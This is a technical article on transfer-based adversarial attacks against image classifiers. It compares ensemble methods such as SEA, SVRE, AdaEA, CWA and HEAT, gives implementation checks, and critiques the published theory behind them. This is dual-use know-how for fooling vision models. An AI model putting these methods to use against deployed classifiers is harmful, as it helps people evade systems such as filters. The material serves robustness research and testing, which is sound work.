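Two correct programs can still give different results. According to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021), computations that are mathematically the same may not produce identical bits, and the results for an image can differ slightly depending on whether it is processed alone or in a batch. On Nvidia's Ampere and later chips, PyTorch by default runs convolutions in a format that uses only the first ten bits of each input's mantissa. A tester should turn this off for the comparison.

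The sign function magnifies tiny errors. If a gradient entry is +10⁻¹² in one run and −10⁻¹² in the other, the two images differ by 2α at that pixel value after the step (four levels when α = 2), unless clipping reduces the difference. The next gradients are then computed from different images, so the difference can spread. Checking that the final pixel values match within a small tolerance is therefore a poor test.

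It is better to give both programs the same image, compare one step, and repeat this for several images along the path. Where the signs disagree, the gradient entries should be tiny compared with typical ones. Repeating the comparison in double precision, which keeps about 16 digits instead of seven, should remove nearly all the disagreements caused by rounding, but any caused by a fault in the code will remain.

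Even with μ = 0, Torchattacks' MI-FGSM may diverge from its BIM because the two clip differently. The BIM code clips the image against its upper and lower limits, while the MI-FGSM code subtracts the clean image, clips the difference and adds the clean image back. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but subtracting and re-adding can introduce a small numerical error, according to a comment in the CleverHans code.

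The same program may also give different results from one run to the next. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) explains that the library behind its convolutions may pick a different algorithm on each run, and that the faster implementations of attention, the main operation in vision transformers, have non-deterministic backward passes by default. Setting a random seed doesn't solve either problem. The tester has to turn off the automatic choice of convolution algorithm and require deterministic algorithms, with PyTorch set to raise an error rather than a warning when none exists.

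### Which runs to compare

With the settings matched, these comparisons cover most of the single-network code. "Rounding" means sign disagreements only where the gradient is close to zero.

| Run | Compare with | Expected difference | What a larger mismatch suggests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I-FGSM | the same run again | none | random start, dropout or non-deterministic algorithms |
| Ensemble code, K = 1 and μ = 0, under each averaging rule | I-FGSM | rounding | wrong loss, label, resizing or normalisation |
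| Two identical copies, each with weight 1/2 | one copy | rounding | logits summed instead of averaged, or dropout |
| K = 1, weight 1/2, averaged loss or predictions | weight 1 | rounding | averaging in the wrong place |
| MI-FGSM, μ = 0 | I-FGSM | rounding | code that ignores μ, or a NaN |
| I-FGSM, T = 1 and α = ε | FGSM | rounding | a random start, or α on the wrong pixel scale |
| PGD without a random start | I-FGSM | rounding | different default step sizes or numbers of steps |
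| Only model switched off, μ = 0 | clean image | none | a switch with no effect, or a NaN |

Two copies make a cleaner test than three because computers can halve a number exactly, barring extremely small values, while 1/3 always involves rounding.

If an ensemble attack averages logits, changing the weight of its only model from 1 to 1/2 should change some gradient signs when there are many classes. If no signs change, the code probably either rescales the weights to add up to 1, which is harmless, or doesn't average logits at all.

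With K = 1, all three rules should give the same loss, so the loss values are worth comparing as well as the images. A common mistake is to average the probabilities and then pass them to a cross-entropy function that expects logits and applies softmax again. With 1,000 classes, the loss then always lies between 5.91 and 6.91, even if the network gives the correct class a probability of 1. With several models, the averaged loss should never fall below the loss of the averaged predictions or of the averaged logits, apart from rounding, and the code can check this at every step.

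Single-model tests can't show whether the code combines different models correctly. Averaging the signs of the gradients, or using the models in turn, also reduces to I-FGSM when K = 1 or all the copies are identical. The earlier two-class example can fill this gap, because its answers are known. With a and b as the changes to the two pixel values, the models have these margins, where c was −1 in the original example:

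m₁ = 4 − a + b
m₂ = c + 0.5a − 0.8b

Each model's logits are its margin and 0. An untargeted attack with equal weights, starting from a = b = 0, should take these first steps:

| How the code combines the models | c = −1 | c = −4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Averaged loss | (−, +) | (−, +) |
| Averaged predictions | (−, +) | (+, −) |
| Averaged logits | (+, −) | (+, −) |
| Averaged signs | no movement | no movement |

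No two rows match in both columns, so two runs are enough to identify the rule. If code that uses the models in turn starts with the first model, its first step can look like averaged logits, but its second step will be (−, +).

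## Choosing the source models: how many and how different

An attacker who can download dozens of trained networks must choose how many and which ones to use when crafting an adversarial image. Early ImageNet experiments gave a strong reason to use more than one.

### Four networks against a fifth

For each of their 100 photographs, Liu and colleagues hand-picked a target class far in meaning from the correct one. Images crafted on one of their five networks were classified as the target by another network at most 4% of the time. When they crafted the images on four networks, the fifth classified 11% to 46% of them as the target, depending on which one was held out.

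Liu's group used 100 iterations of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel value, rather than a sign attack, and set no limit on how far a value could move. The targeted images crafted on four networks had a root mean square error (RMSE) of about 30 levels, compared with 23 for those crafted on one. The extra distortion doesn't explain the gain, because the target class still transferred at most 5% of the time when they raised the single-source images to an RMSE of 31. But no perturbation within ε = 16 can have an RMSE above 16, so these success rates don't carry over to that limit.

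The table compares four sources with the best single source for each held-out network. The targeted columns use images of similar distortion. The untargeted columns give the network's remaining accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Held-out network | Target class, best single source | Target class, four sources | Accuracy, best single source | Accuracy, four sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
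| ResNet-152 | 5% | 38% | 19% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% | 13% | 1% |
| ResNet-50 | 2% | 46% | 17% | 2% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% | 19% | 6% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 5% | 5% |

The untargeted images crafted on four networks also had less distortion, with an RMSE of about 17 compared with 23. GoogLeNet is the one case where a single source, VGG-16, matched all four, though it needed the larger perturbation to do so. (The paper's text puts the lowest single-source accuracy at 12%, which its own table contradicts.)

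Three of the five networks are ResNets, so when one was held out, the other two were among the four sources. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no similar network among their sources, and the target class transferred to them least. When VGG-16 was itself a source, it gave the target class on at least 97% of images, more than any other network, so it isn't inherently hard to fool. This suggests that transfer depends on how similar the held-out network is to the sources, although five networks are too few to be sure.

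Liu's group also sent targeted images to Clarifai.com. They judged the returned label to be close to the target for 18% of the images crafted on four networks and 2% of those crafted on VGG-16.

Adding source models did not help targeted one-step attacks. When FGSM images were crafted on four networks, no network, including those four, assigned the target class to more than 1% of the images, even at an RMSE of 30.

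### Nearly orthogonal gradients, aligned boundaries

Liu's group measured the angle between the gradients of each pair of networks to find out why some images transfer. The average cosine was between 0.01 and 0.04, so they called the gradients almost orthogonal. They suggested that the gradient of a four-network ensemble would also be almost orthogonal to each source network's gradient, and that this was why one-step ensemble attacks did poorly.

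An ensemble step is still useful when the source models' gradients are orthogonal, though it is weaker on each model. If K gradients have equal length and are exactly orthogonal, their mean has a cosine of 1/√K with each of them. For four networks this is 0.5, an angle of 60°. To first order, a step along the mean then raises each network's loss half as much as a step of the same length along that network's own gradient.

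A sign step that has a cosine of only 0.02 with an unseen network's gradient still changes the loss about ten times as much as a random step. This is because a random pattern of signs in 268,203 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/√268,203, or 0.0019, with any given gradient. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, the step changes the loss about eight times as much as a random one. This fits the tests with random noise, in which the five networks still classified 67% to 86% of images correctly at an RMSE of about 24. They classified only 5% to 39% correctly when the images had been crafted on another network with similar distortion.

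The overlap, a cosine of 0.02, is still small compared with that of a white-box step. If the entries of a network's gradient follow a normal distribution, the sign of that gradient has a cosine of about 0.8 with the gradient itself, which is 40 times as large. The gradients at the clean image can't fully explain why most untargeted adversarial images transferred.

Liu's group looked for the rest of the explanation in larger changes to the image. They plotted each network's predictions on a plane through one photograph of an anemone fish, with VGG-16's gradient as one axis and a random orthogonal direction as the other. Each of the five networks classified the image correctly only in a central region, and the edges of the five regions lined up well. The regions were also narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction, so a smaller change along the gradient was enough to make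 every network misclassify the image.

VGG-16's region had a small hole that the other networks' regions lacked, so an image in that hole fools only VGG-16. Dong's group later blamed this kind of irregularity for overfitting to one source model.

The plots also suggest why single-step targeted attacks fail. No network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels across the plane, so a straight line from the image will rarely reach a class chosen in advance, whereas an iterated attack can change direction towards it. On a second plane, which contained the targeted perturbation from a four-network attack, the regions that the source networks assigned to the target class overlapped closely. The corresponding region for the held-out ResNet-101 was smaller but had nearly the same centre. An attack that ends near the middle of the overlap therefore has a better chance of transferring than one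 that stops at its edge. Both planes come from the same photograph, so they can only illustrate the idea.

Networks fooled by the same image sometimes give it the same wrong label. Among untargeted images crafted on VGG-16 that fooled both networks in a pair, this happened 13% to 40% of the time, depending on the pair, even though each image had 999 possible wrong labels.

### A theory of transferability error

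Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, treat networks as random draws from a population. Let L_P(x) be the average loss over the whole population and L_E(x) the average loss over the K sources. The attack can only maximise L_E, but the attacker wants a high L_P. If x_best is the allowed image with the highest L_P, the transferability error of an image x* is:

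TE(x*) = L_P(x_best) − L_P(x*)

The error is zero when no other allowed image would do more damage across the population.

This gives a mathematical form to Dong's analogy with training a model, in which the source models are the training examples. L_E corresponds to the training loss and L_P to the expected loss on new data. One standard result of learning theory then carries over directly:

TE(x*) ≤ 2 sup |L_P(x) − L_E(x)|

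Here sup means the largest value over all images. The proof assumes that x* maximises L_E. If an attack stops short of the maximum, as one with ten sign steps usually will, the right side grows by the shortfall.

Yao's group also splits the error into parts. Suppose each network outputs one number f(x), the correct label y is +1 or −1, and the loss is (f(x) − y)². The average of a squared difference always equals the squared difference of the average plus a variance, so:

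TE(x*) = L_P(x_best) − (mean of f(x*) − y)² − variance of f(x*)

They call the second term vulnerability and the third diversity. Increasing either reduces the error, so they conclude that an attacker should choose sources that are both strong and diverse.

The formula is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it alone. Both terms are averages over the whole population, so the choice of sources affects them only through the image that the attack produces. A higher average loss also doesn't guarantee more successes. If the correct label is +1 and an image makes two networks output −1 and −1, vulnerability is 4, diversity is 0, and both networks are wrong. If another image makes them output 0.2 and −2.2, vulnerability is still 4 and diversity rises to 1.44. By this theory the second image transfers better, but it fools only one of the two networks.

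The main theorem bounds the error in terms of the number of sources. With probability at least 1 − δ:

TE(x*) ≤ 4R + √( (18γβ²/K) · ln(2^(2+1/γ) · H^(1/α) / δ) )

β is the largest possible loss, α is any number above 1, and γ = α/(α − 1). R is a Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely some image could make the sources' losses follow a random pattern of plus and minus signs. For fully connected networks, Yao's group shows that R is at most a constant divided by √K, and that the constant grows with the size of the weights. H measures how strongly the networks' weights depend on each other, and it equals 1 if they are independent.

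In the analogy with training, source models play the role of training examples. Ordinary learning theory assumes that examples are independent, but source models usually learn from the same or similar photographs. H accounts for this dependence. The more the models depend on each other, the larger H becomes and the weaker the guarantee.

The bound supports using more sources, making them less dependent and, if the attack overfits, making them simpler. But it is much too loose to determine how many sources are enough. If β = 1, the error can never exceed 1. With fully independent networks and δ = 0.05, the square root alone is above 1 for any K below 92, so the bound is uninformative in that range even if R is zero. Quadrupling the number of sources halves both terms, but attackers typically use fewer than five.

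Some of the theory's assumptions are less restrictive than they look. It uses an L2 budget, but the argument behind the first inequality also works for an L∞ budget, and Yao's group derives a split for a multi-class loss. A more serious assumption is that the target comes from the same population as the sources. An appendix relaxes this, but the main theorem doesn't cover an attacker who has only convolutional networks and faces a vision transformer.

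To test the theory, Yao's group trained 54 small networks on each of three datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They combined six architectures, three fully connected and three convolutional, with three ways of transforming the training images and three strengths of weight decay. They then used MI-FGSM to attack a separately trained ResNet-18. The attacks succeeded more often as the group added source models, up to 18 in one attack.

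These experiments support adding more source models better than they support diversity, which, as the theory defines it, contributed almost nothing to the result. Over the course of an attack, the variance was about ten times smaller than the loss. As the number of sources grew on CIFAR-10, diversity was about 100 times smaller than vulnerability and sometimes fell while attack success kept rising.

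### How success grows with the number of sources

The cosines give a rough idea of what to expect. Suppose every pair of networks, including the target, has gradients of equal length with cosine c. The mean of K source gradients then has this cosine with the target's gradient:

c√K / √(1 + (K − 1)c)

With c = 0.02, this is 0.020 for one source, 0.039 for four and 0.076 for twenty. It cannot exceed √c, or 0.141. Averaging cancels what is peculiar to each source and keeps what the sources share with the target, but eventually little is left to cancel. The calculation predicts quick gains at first and slower ones later, though it covers only one small step and assumes that all the networks are equally related, which real ones aren't.

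*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* tested MI-FGSM with 1 to 20 ImageNet networks as source models. It reports that success on eight unseen target models kept rising as sources were added, but levelled off as the number neared 20.

*Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also finds that attack success on seven unseen classifiers, including Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt, rises regularly with the number of source models. The loss fell exponentially with the number of sources, much faster than the 1/√K in Yao's bound. The regularity holds only on average, because with few sources, success varied widely depending on which ones the attack used. A comparison between, say, three sources and four therefore needs several different sets of each size, or the choice of models may hide the effect of their number.

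Cai and colleagues compared 4, 10 and 20 source models in targeted attacks at ε = 16 and also found that more models worked better. Their attack queries the target and adjusts the models' weights in response, so the gain may come partly from having more weights to adjust.

### Drawing a few networks at each step

Using all 20 networks at every step takes five times as much computation as using four. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* avoids most of this by changing the sources during the attack. Its Selective Ensemble Attack (SEA) works as follows:

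1. Draw m networks at random from the s available ones.
2. Average their logits with equal weights and take one MI-FGSM step.
3. Repeat with a new draw until T steps are done.

If an attack randomly draws m of s networks at each of T steps, the chance that it never draws a given network is (1 − m/s)^T, so it uses s(1 − (1 − m/s)^T) different networks on average. With four drawn from 20 at each of ten steps, that is about 18 networks, though each step still computes only four gradients.

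The table gives average success rates at ε = 16 on eight targets: two convolutional networks, two vision transformers and four defended models. Each base attack was combined with three ways of using the available networks.

| Base attack | Same four at every step | Four drawn from 20 | All 20 at every step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MI-FGSM | 72.6% | 88.4% | 93.2% |
| VMI-FGSM | 85.9% | 91.9% | 96.4% |
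| PGN | 92.9% | 95.9% | 97.6% |

Using all 20 networks improved MI-FGSM over a fixed set of four. Using four networks but changing them at each step gave about three quarters of that gain with a fifth of the computation. Attacks that already average gradients at nearby points gained less, partly because they had less room to improve. Across eight base attacks, changing the networks gave an average gain of 8.5 points over the fixed set.

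Two further tests suggest that the number of different networks used in total matters more than the number used in each step. In the first, which used three networks per step, choosing them from a pool of four instead of using the same three raised average success on four defended models from 30.8% to 35.1%, close to the 35.2% from using all four at every step. In the second, the attack drew two networks per step from a pool of 20. Preventing repeats, so that each network was used exactly once in ten steps, raised success from 83.5% to 85.5%.

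The paper attributes these gains to more varied gradients, but its measurements of gradient similarity are weak evidence for this, weaker than the success rates. Going from three networks to four lowered the average cosine similarity between consecutive steps from 0.0023 to 0.0022, which is too small a change to explain a gain of more than four points by itself.

With four networks per step, enlarging the pool from 4 to 20 helped considerably, and enlarging it from 20 to 40 helped much less. A ten-step attack uses only about 26 different networks from a pool of 40, so the second gain may be smaller partly because the attack has so few steps.

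SEA also did better in targeted attacks. With a pool of four networks, three per step, 100 steps and a step size of 2, its success rate averaged 33.1% on four adversarially trained networks, compared with 22.1% for a fixed set of three. SEA needs memory for the whole pool. Twenty networks took up about a fifth of the memory on a 24 GB graphics card, though loading networks only when they are used reduces this but takes longer.

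### Similar and different architectures

The same paper compared four source models from one family with four from different families. Its averages include VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 as targets, although some of the ensembles contain those networks. The averages below exclude these two targets and cover the other six (two vision transformers and four defended models). The attack is MI-FGSM with all four sources used at every step.

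| Four sources | Average over six targets |
| --- | --- |
| VGG | 55.2% |
| ResNet | 65.6% |
| DPN | 67.4% |
| DenseNet | 69.9% |
| One from each family | 71.9% |

The mixed set did best, but it beat the DenseNets by only two points, while the DenseNets beat the VGGs by nearly 15. Among convolutional networks, choosing a good family can matter more than mixing families. Mixing still makes sense when the tester doesn't know which family is best, since the mixed set did best even though it included a VGG network.

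The four-network set in the SEA comparison averaged 66.7% on these six targets, and SEA averaged 85.3%, a gap of 18.6 points. A better choice of four networks would therefore have narrowed the gap by only about five points.

Architecture matters much more when the target is of a different kind from the sources. Starting from three convolutional networks, *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* added a fourth to the pool and tested SEA on two convolutional networks and two vision transformers:

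| Source models | MobileNet v2 | DPN-131 | DeiT-B (transformer) | PiT-B (transformer) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-101, DenseNet-161, VGG-11 | 96.1% | 94.7% | 58.8% | 66.3% |
| with ResNet-50 | 97.2% | 97.5% | 63.7% | 69.9% |
| with ViT-B (transformer) | 97.1% | 95.9% | 84.4% | 77.9% |
| with CaiT-S (transformer) | 96.8% | 96.1% | 93.8% | 84.0% |

Adding ResNet-50 raised success on DeiT-B by about five points, while adding a transformer raised it by 26 to 35 points. The rate with CaiT may have been particularly high because CaiT is closely related to DeiT. On DPN-131, success was less than two points lower with a transformer than with ResNet-50. A tester who doesn't know the target's architecture should therefore include at least one network of each main kind before adding more of the same kind.

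### Building an ensemble from one network

For medical scans or other specialised images, a tester may not find several trained networks. Three older methods make variants of a single network. Ghost Networks applies dropout and perturbs the skip connections, so each pass runs through a slightly different network. LGV (large geometric vicinity) continues training at a high learning rate and keeps copies of the weights along the way. MBA (More Bayesian Attack) fine-tunes the network once to estimate a probability distribution over its weights, then samples networks from that distribution.

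Wang and colleagues compared all three using an ensemble of ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet v2 and Inception v3. Their overall averages include these four networks as targets, so the table only includes results for four vision transformers and HGD, a defence that removes noise from the image. The first row comes from their single-source attack tests.

| Sources | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin | HGD |
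| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, MI-FGSM | 14.5% | 22.5% | 26.2% | 28.1% | 17.9% |
| Ghost Networks | 18.2% | 29.3% | 41.5% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| LGV | 28.0% | 35.8% | 58.8% | 55.9% | 58.2% |
| MBA | 53.7% | 60.7% | 87.3% | 82.1% | 90.8% |
| Four different networks | 32.2% | 52.6% | 67.5% | 65.3% | 63.0% |

Dropout variants helped least, and their 9.9% on Swin is so far from the other results that it may be an error. Wang's group attributes the weakness of such ensembles to a lack of diversity. But MBA beat the four-network ensemble on all five of these targets, so different architectures may not be necessary.

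In that comparison, MBA may have had access to variants of more than one network, which would make its lead weaker evidence of what a single network can do. The benchmark lists all four networks as sources for every attack in this group. Ghost Networks fooled three of them only 52% to 77% of the time, which suggests that it used ResNet-50 alone, but MBA fooled all four almost every time.

Li, He and colleagues, in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model’s Training*, use networks that training produces anyway. They save checkpoints while a network trains and choose among them by the gap between training accuracy and validation accuracy. A large gap means that the network has fitted details of its training images that don't generalise. The selection has three steps:

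1. Discard checkpoints whose validation accuracy is below 60% of the final value.
2. Give each remaining checkpoint a score proportional to exp(−gap).
3. Keep the highest-scoring checkpoints until their scores add up to 98% of the total.

The attack then averages the gradients of the chosen checkpoints with equal weights. Implementations have to measure the gap in percentage points, because with a fraction between 0 and 1, the top 40 of 100 checkpoints could account for at most 64% of the total score. Li's group found that they accounted for nearly all of it.

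These are average success rates on ImageNet for I-FGSM at ε = 16 with ten steps:

| Sources | Four convolutional targets | Four transformer targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, Inception v3, ViT-Tiny and DeiT-Tiny | 52.4% | 37.6% |
| LGV copies of ResNet-18 | 85.2% | 29.1% |
| ResNet-18 checkpoints | 89.1% | 33.3% |
| ResNet-18 checkpoints, four drawn per step | 82.1% | 26.8% |
| Checkpoints of ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny | 91.1% | 61.8% |

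The full checkpoint attack computes many more gradients per step than the four-network ensemble, so the fourth row is the fairer comparison. With four checkpoints per step, the attack still beat the ensemble by about 30 points on convolutional targets but trailed it by 11 on transformers. Half of the ensemble's sources were transformers, which probably helped it on transformer targets and hurt it on convolutional ones.

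A comparison on CIFAR-10 avoids that problem because all the sources and targets were convolutional. Four fully trained networks of different architectures reached 91.7%, and 40 such networks, ten per architecture, reached 98.2%. Forty checkpoints from a single ResNet-18 training run reached 99.9%. All these rates are close to 100%, so the order of the last two matters less than the fact that one training run was enough to match 40.

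Picking checkpoints uniformly at random instead of by their scores lowered the attack's success rate on ImageNet from 89.1% to 80.8% against convolutional targets and from 33.3% to 27.8% against transformers. Adding the lowest-scoring checkpoints to a good set also reduced success, so extra sources can hurt when they are badly overfitted. This agrees with the advice from Yao's theory to prefer simpler sources when overfitting is a problem.

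The method doesn't need the target's training data. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues trained a source on 5,000 images and the targets on the other 45,000, and the attack still succeeded 98.4% of the time. A source trained on ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes reached 98.2%. The attack transfers less well to a different kind of architecture. With ResNet-18 checkpoints as sources, it succeeded against transformers 33.3% of the time. Adding momentum raised this to 53.2%, while adding checkpoints from one small transformer instead of momentum raised it to 61.8%.

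## Weighting source models whose gradients disagree

Adding a source model can weaken an attack. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, crafted CIFAR-10 images on three small vision transformers with equal weights and fooled three other transformers 69.8% of the time. When they added a ResNet-18 to the sources, the rate fell to 54.5%. Averaging can fail when one model's gradient is much larger than the others' or when the gradients point in conflicting directions.

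### Large gradients and conflicting ones

Suppose an image has two pixel values, and the loss gradients of two source models are (0.9, −0.6) and (−0.1, 0.2). The table shows what a sign step of size 1 does to each model's loss, to first order:

| How the attack combines the gradients | Combined gradient | Step | Change in loss, model 1 | Change in loss, model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | (0.4, −0.2) | (+, −) | +1.5 | −0.3 |
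| Divide each by its L1 norm, then average | (0.13, 0.13) | (+, +) | +0.3 | +0.1 |

The plain average has the same sign as model 1's gradient for both pixel values, so the attack step lowers model 2's loss. Normalising each gradient before averaging gives a step that raises both losses, although it raises model 1's much less. Averaging the signs of the two gradients would leave the image unchanged.

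Normalising only corrects for size. If model 2's gradient were (−0.3, 0.2), exactly opposite to model 1's, the normalised gradients would cancel.

Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ViT-EnsembleAttack*, found that Visformer-S dominated an attack that averaged the losses of four transformers. After ten steps, the attack fooled Visformer-S on nearly all images, but fooled ViT-B and a version of DeiT-B on fewer than 80%. Visformer-S also had the largest loss throughout, and they attribute its influence to this. Their explanation is consistent with how an averaged loss favours models that the image already fools.

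Gradients of different networks are generally nearly orthogonal, but Chen, Yin and colleagues found them more closely aligned when the architectures were more similar. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used random noise to replace the regions that most influenced a ResNet-18 in 1,000 ImageNet images. Accuracy fell by up to 30% on convolutional networks but by less than 10% on transformers. A perturbation concentrated on the regions that matter to one kind of network may therefore have little effect on the other.

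### SVRE: correcting one model's gradient by the average

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, borrowed a technique for training on random samples of data. Their attack, SVRE, explores with one model at a time but corrects each gradient for that model's difference from the average. Each step of the attack works as follows:

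1. Compute the gradient of the combined loss at the current image xₜ, and call it g.
2. Copy xₜ to a trial image x̃. Then repeat M times: pick a source model k at random, compute ∇Jₖ(x̃) − ∇Jₖ(xₜ) + g, add the result to an inner running sum, and move x̃ along the sign of that sum.
3. Discard the trial image. Add the inner sum to the running sum from MI-FGSM and take an ordinary sign step from xₜ.

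If g is the average of the models' gradients, the correction averages to zero over the random choice of k and only reduces how much the gradient varies with that choice. In their experiments, Xiong and colleagues averaged the models' logits instead, so g is not the average gradient and the correction also adds a constant offset.

With M = 1, the trial image is still xₜ, so the two gradients of model k cancel and the attack uses only g, which makes it the plain ensemble attack. According to the paper, M = 0 gives the plain attack, but its printed algorithm would then never change the image. The algorithm also divides g by the number of models, although the loss already averages over them.

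With four source models, the default M is 16. Each inner iteration needs two gradients, so a step takes 36 gradients instead of four, or nine times the computation. Because ∇Jₖ(xₜ) doesn't change during the inner loop, code that averages losses could store these gradients and compute only 20 per step.

On ImageNet, with ε = 16 and ten steps, Xiong's group crafted adversarial images on three convolutional networks and tested them on a fourth. SVRE raised the average success rate from 62.8% to 79.0% with I-FGSM and from 84.1% to 93.6% with MI-FGSM. Against three networks with ensemble adversarial training, it raised the rate with MI-FGSM from 44.0% to 54.2%.

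With one source model, ∇J₁(xₜ) equals g, so the correction is zero, but the inner steps remain. SVRE then becomes a look-ahead attack that takes M trial steps along the model's gradients before setting the update direction. It matches I-FGSM only if M is 1 and there is no momentum.

### AdaEA: weights by transfer, and a filter

AdaEA, the method of Chen, Yin and colleagues, gives more weight to models whose gradients also work on the other sources. Before each step, it moves the image a trial step along each model's gradient and measures every model's loss on the result. Write sₖ,ᵢ for the loss of model k after a step along model i's gradient. The weights are:

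ρᵢ = β/(K − 1) · Σ sₖ,ᵢ / sₖ,ₖ, with the sum over every model k other than i
w = softmax(ρ₁, ..., ρ_K)

The ratio compares the step computed from model i with the step computed from model k. With β = 10, the paper's setting, two models with average ratios of 0.5 and 0.4 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The attack then averages logits with these weights.

AdaEA filters out the gradient at pixels where the models disagree. At each pixel, it treats the three colour values of each model's gradient as a vector, computes the cosine between each pair of vectors, and averages the cosines. Where the average is −0.3 or less, it sets the combined gradient to zero, so a sign step without momentum leaves that pixel unchanged.

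The effect of this threshold depends on the number of source models. The average cosine between K directions can't fall below −1/(K − 1), so with five or more models the filter never removes anything. If the directions were random, it would remove about 35% of pixels with two models and about 3.5% with four. Chen, Yin and colleagues tuned the threshold with two models and ran their main tests with four. Their printed formula, unlike their text, applies the threshold to each model's own average, which would remove more pixels. Anyone using the filter should check how many pixels it removes.

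The main tests used ResNet-18, Inception v3, ViT-Tiny and DeiT-Tiny as sources, with ε = 8 and 20 steps of size 2. On CIFAR-10, average success on eight unseen networks rose from 26.6% with equal weights to 45.1% with AdaEA. On ImageNet it rose only from 46.4% to 49.4%. In a separate CIFAR-10 test of AdaEA's weights and filter, success rose from 27.3% to 39.8% with the weights alone, 42.4% with the filter alone and 44.8% with both. In the test that opened this section, adding the ResNet-18 no longer lowered success on transformers when AdaEA was used. Success was 72.7% without the ResNet-18 and 72.8% with it.

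With one source model, both formulas divide by zero because K − 1 = 0. If the code sets the weight to 1 and skips the filter, the attack reduces to I-FGSM.

### CWA: flat regions and aligned gradients

The common weakness attack, CWA, comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*. They approximate each model's loss by a quadratic around its nearest optimum, and conclude that an image should transfer well if the loss is flat there and the image is close to every model's optimum. Each step has three parts:

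1. Take a small step against the gradient of the combined loss, so that the loss falls: x⁰ = Clip(xₜ − r · sign(∇J(xₜ))).
2. Go through the source models in turn. Divide each model's gradient by its L2 norm, add it to an inner running sum m, and move to xᵏ = Clip(xᵏ⁻¹ + βm).
3. Add the total displacement, x^K − xₜ, to an outer running sum and take a sign step from xₜ.

The first part favours flat regions, because the gradient must still raise the loss from a slightly worse starting point. The second part is meant to favour images where the models' gradients align. It also stops a large gradient from dominating, since each model contributes a vector of length 1.

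The theory behind the second part bounds the average squared distance to the optima by a negative constant times the sum of dot products between the models' gradients. This bound fails wherever the gradients agree overall, because it is then negative and a squared distance can't be. It makes sense only near points where the gradients largely cancel.

CWA needs twice as many gradients per step as MI-FGSM. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested it at ε = 16 with ten steps, using four ordinary ResNets, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and a small adversarially trained transformer, XCiT-S12. Against a larger adversarially trained XCiT, the success rate was about 20% with MI-FGSM and about 71% with CWA, and nearly all of the gain came from CWA's second part. They explain that when the logits were averaged, the other source models outweighed the one that resembled the target. The comparison doesn't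 include a plain average of normalised gradients, so it doesn't measure how much the alignment adds.

The gain also depends on the source models. Zou and colleagues tested CWA with I-FGSM on ImageNet at ε = 8, using the same four small networks as AdaEA. CWA raised the attack success rate on transformers from 20.3% to 30.5% but lowered it on convolutional networks from 27.6% to 21.3%.

The paper calls the inner step size β small and sets it to 50, with r and α given on the 0–1 pixel scale. If β is also on that scale, one inner step on a 224 by 224 image moves a typical pixel value by about 33 levels, twice the budget, so clipping determines much of the result.

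With one source model, CWA still uses the backward step and the inner running sum, so it seeks flat regions of that model's loss. Setting both r and the decay factor μ to zero turns it into I-FGSM.

### SMER: one model at a time, with learned weights

Tang and colleagues introduced SMER in 2024. According to Wang and colleagues, it perturbs the image using small random batches of source models and adjusts the models' weights by reinforcement learning. Unlike SVRE, it is not designed to reduce the differences between models. Zou and colleagues suggest that this preserves diversity but makes the update direction less accurate.

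Cao and colleagues found that SMER takes 18.6 times as much computation as plain averaging and about twice as much as SVRE. The extra computation brought little improvement over SVRE in their tests with four transformer sources, ε = 16 and ten steps. With MI-FGSM, both methods averaged 97.4% on eight unseen transformers and about 81% on convolutional networks.

With one source model, SMER has no models to choose between and nothing to reweight, so only the inner loop of repeated steps remains.

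### HEAT: a shared direction before the weights

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability*, first look for a direction that the source models share. Their attack, HEAT, runs as follows:

1. Stack the models' gradients as the rows of a matrix and apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds a set of orthogonal directions and the strength σᵢ of each.
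2. Keep the strongest directions until they account for 70% of the total strength. Add them up, weighted by strength, and take a trial step along the sign of the sum.
3. Compute all the models' gradients at the trial image.
4. Multiply each gradient by two weights, add them up, and apply the sign step to the image from before the trial step.

The first weight is larger for a model whose own step raises the other models' losses, much as in AdaEA. The second combines a model's loss at the trial image with how closely its gradient agrees with the others'. Each step needs two gradients per model, plus K² forward passes for the first weight.

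SVD alone doesn't stop one model's gradient from dominating. For the two gradients in the earlier example, the strongest direction is (0.82, −0.57), which nearly matches model 1's gradient. It accounts for 91% of the total strength, so HEAT would keep only that direction. SVD also doesn't determine the sign of each direction, so (−0.82, 0.57) is equally valid, but a step along it would lower model 1's loss. An implementation has to choose the sign, for example by requiring a positive dot product with the average gradient.

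The weight formulas, as printed, also have problems. The first uses the logarithm of a loss, which is negative when the loss is below 1, as it usually is at the start of an attack. Suppose two models' steps raise a third model's loss to 0.5 and 0.1, and this is the only difference between them. The logarithms are −0.69 and −2.30, and dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.23 and 0.77, so the less effective step gets more weight. According to the text, the second weight includes a factor that should grow with agreement, but the formula takes the reciprocal of the average cosine, which can be huge or negative when the gradients are nearly orthogonal. The released results may come from code that handles these cases differently.

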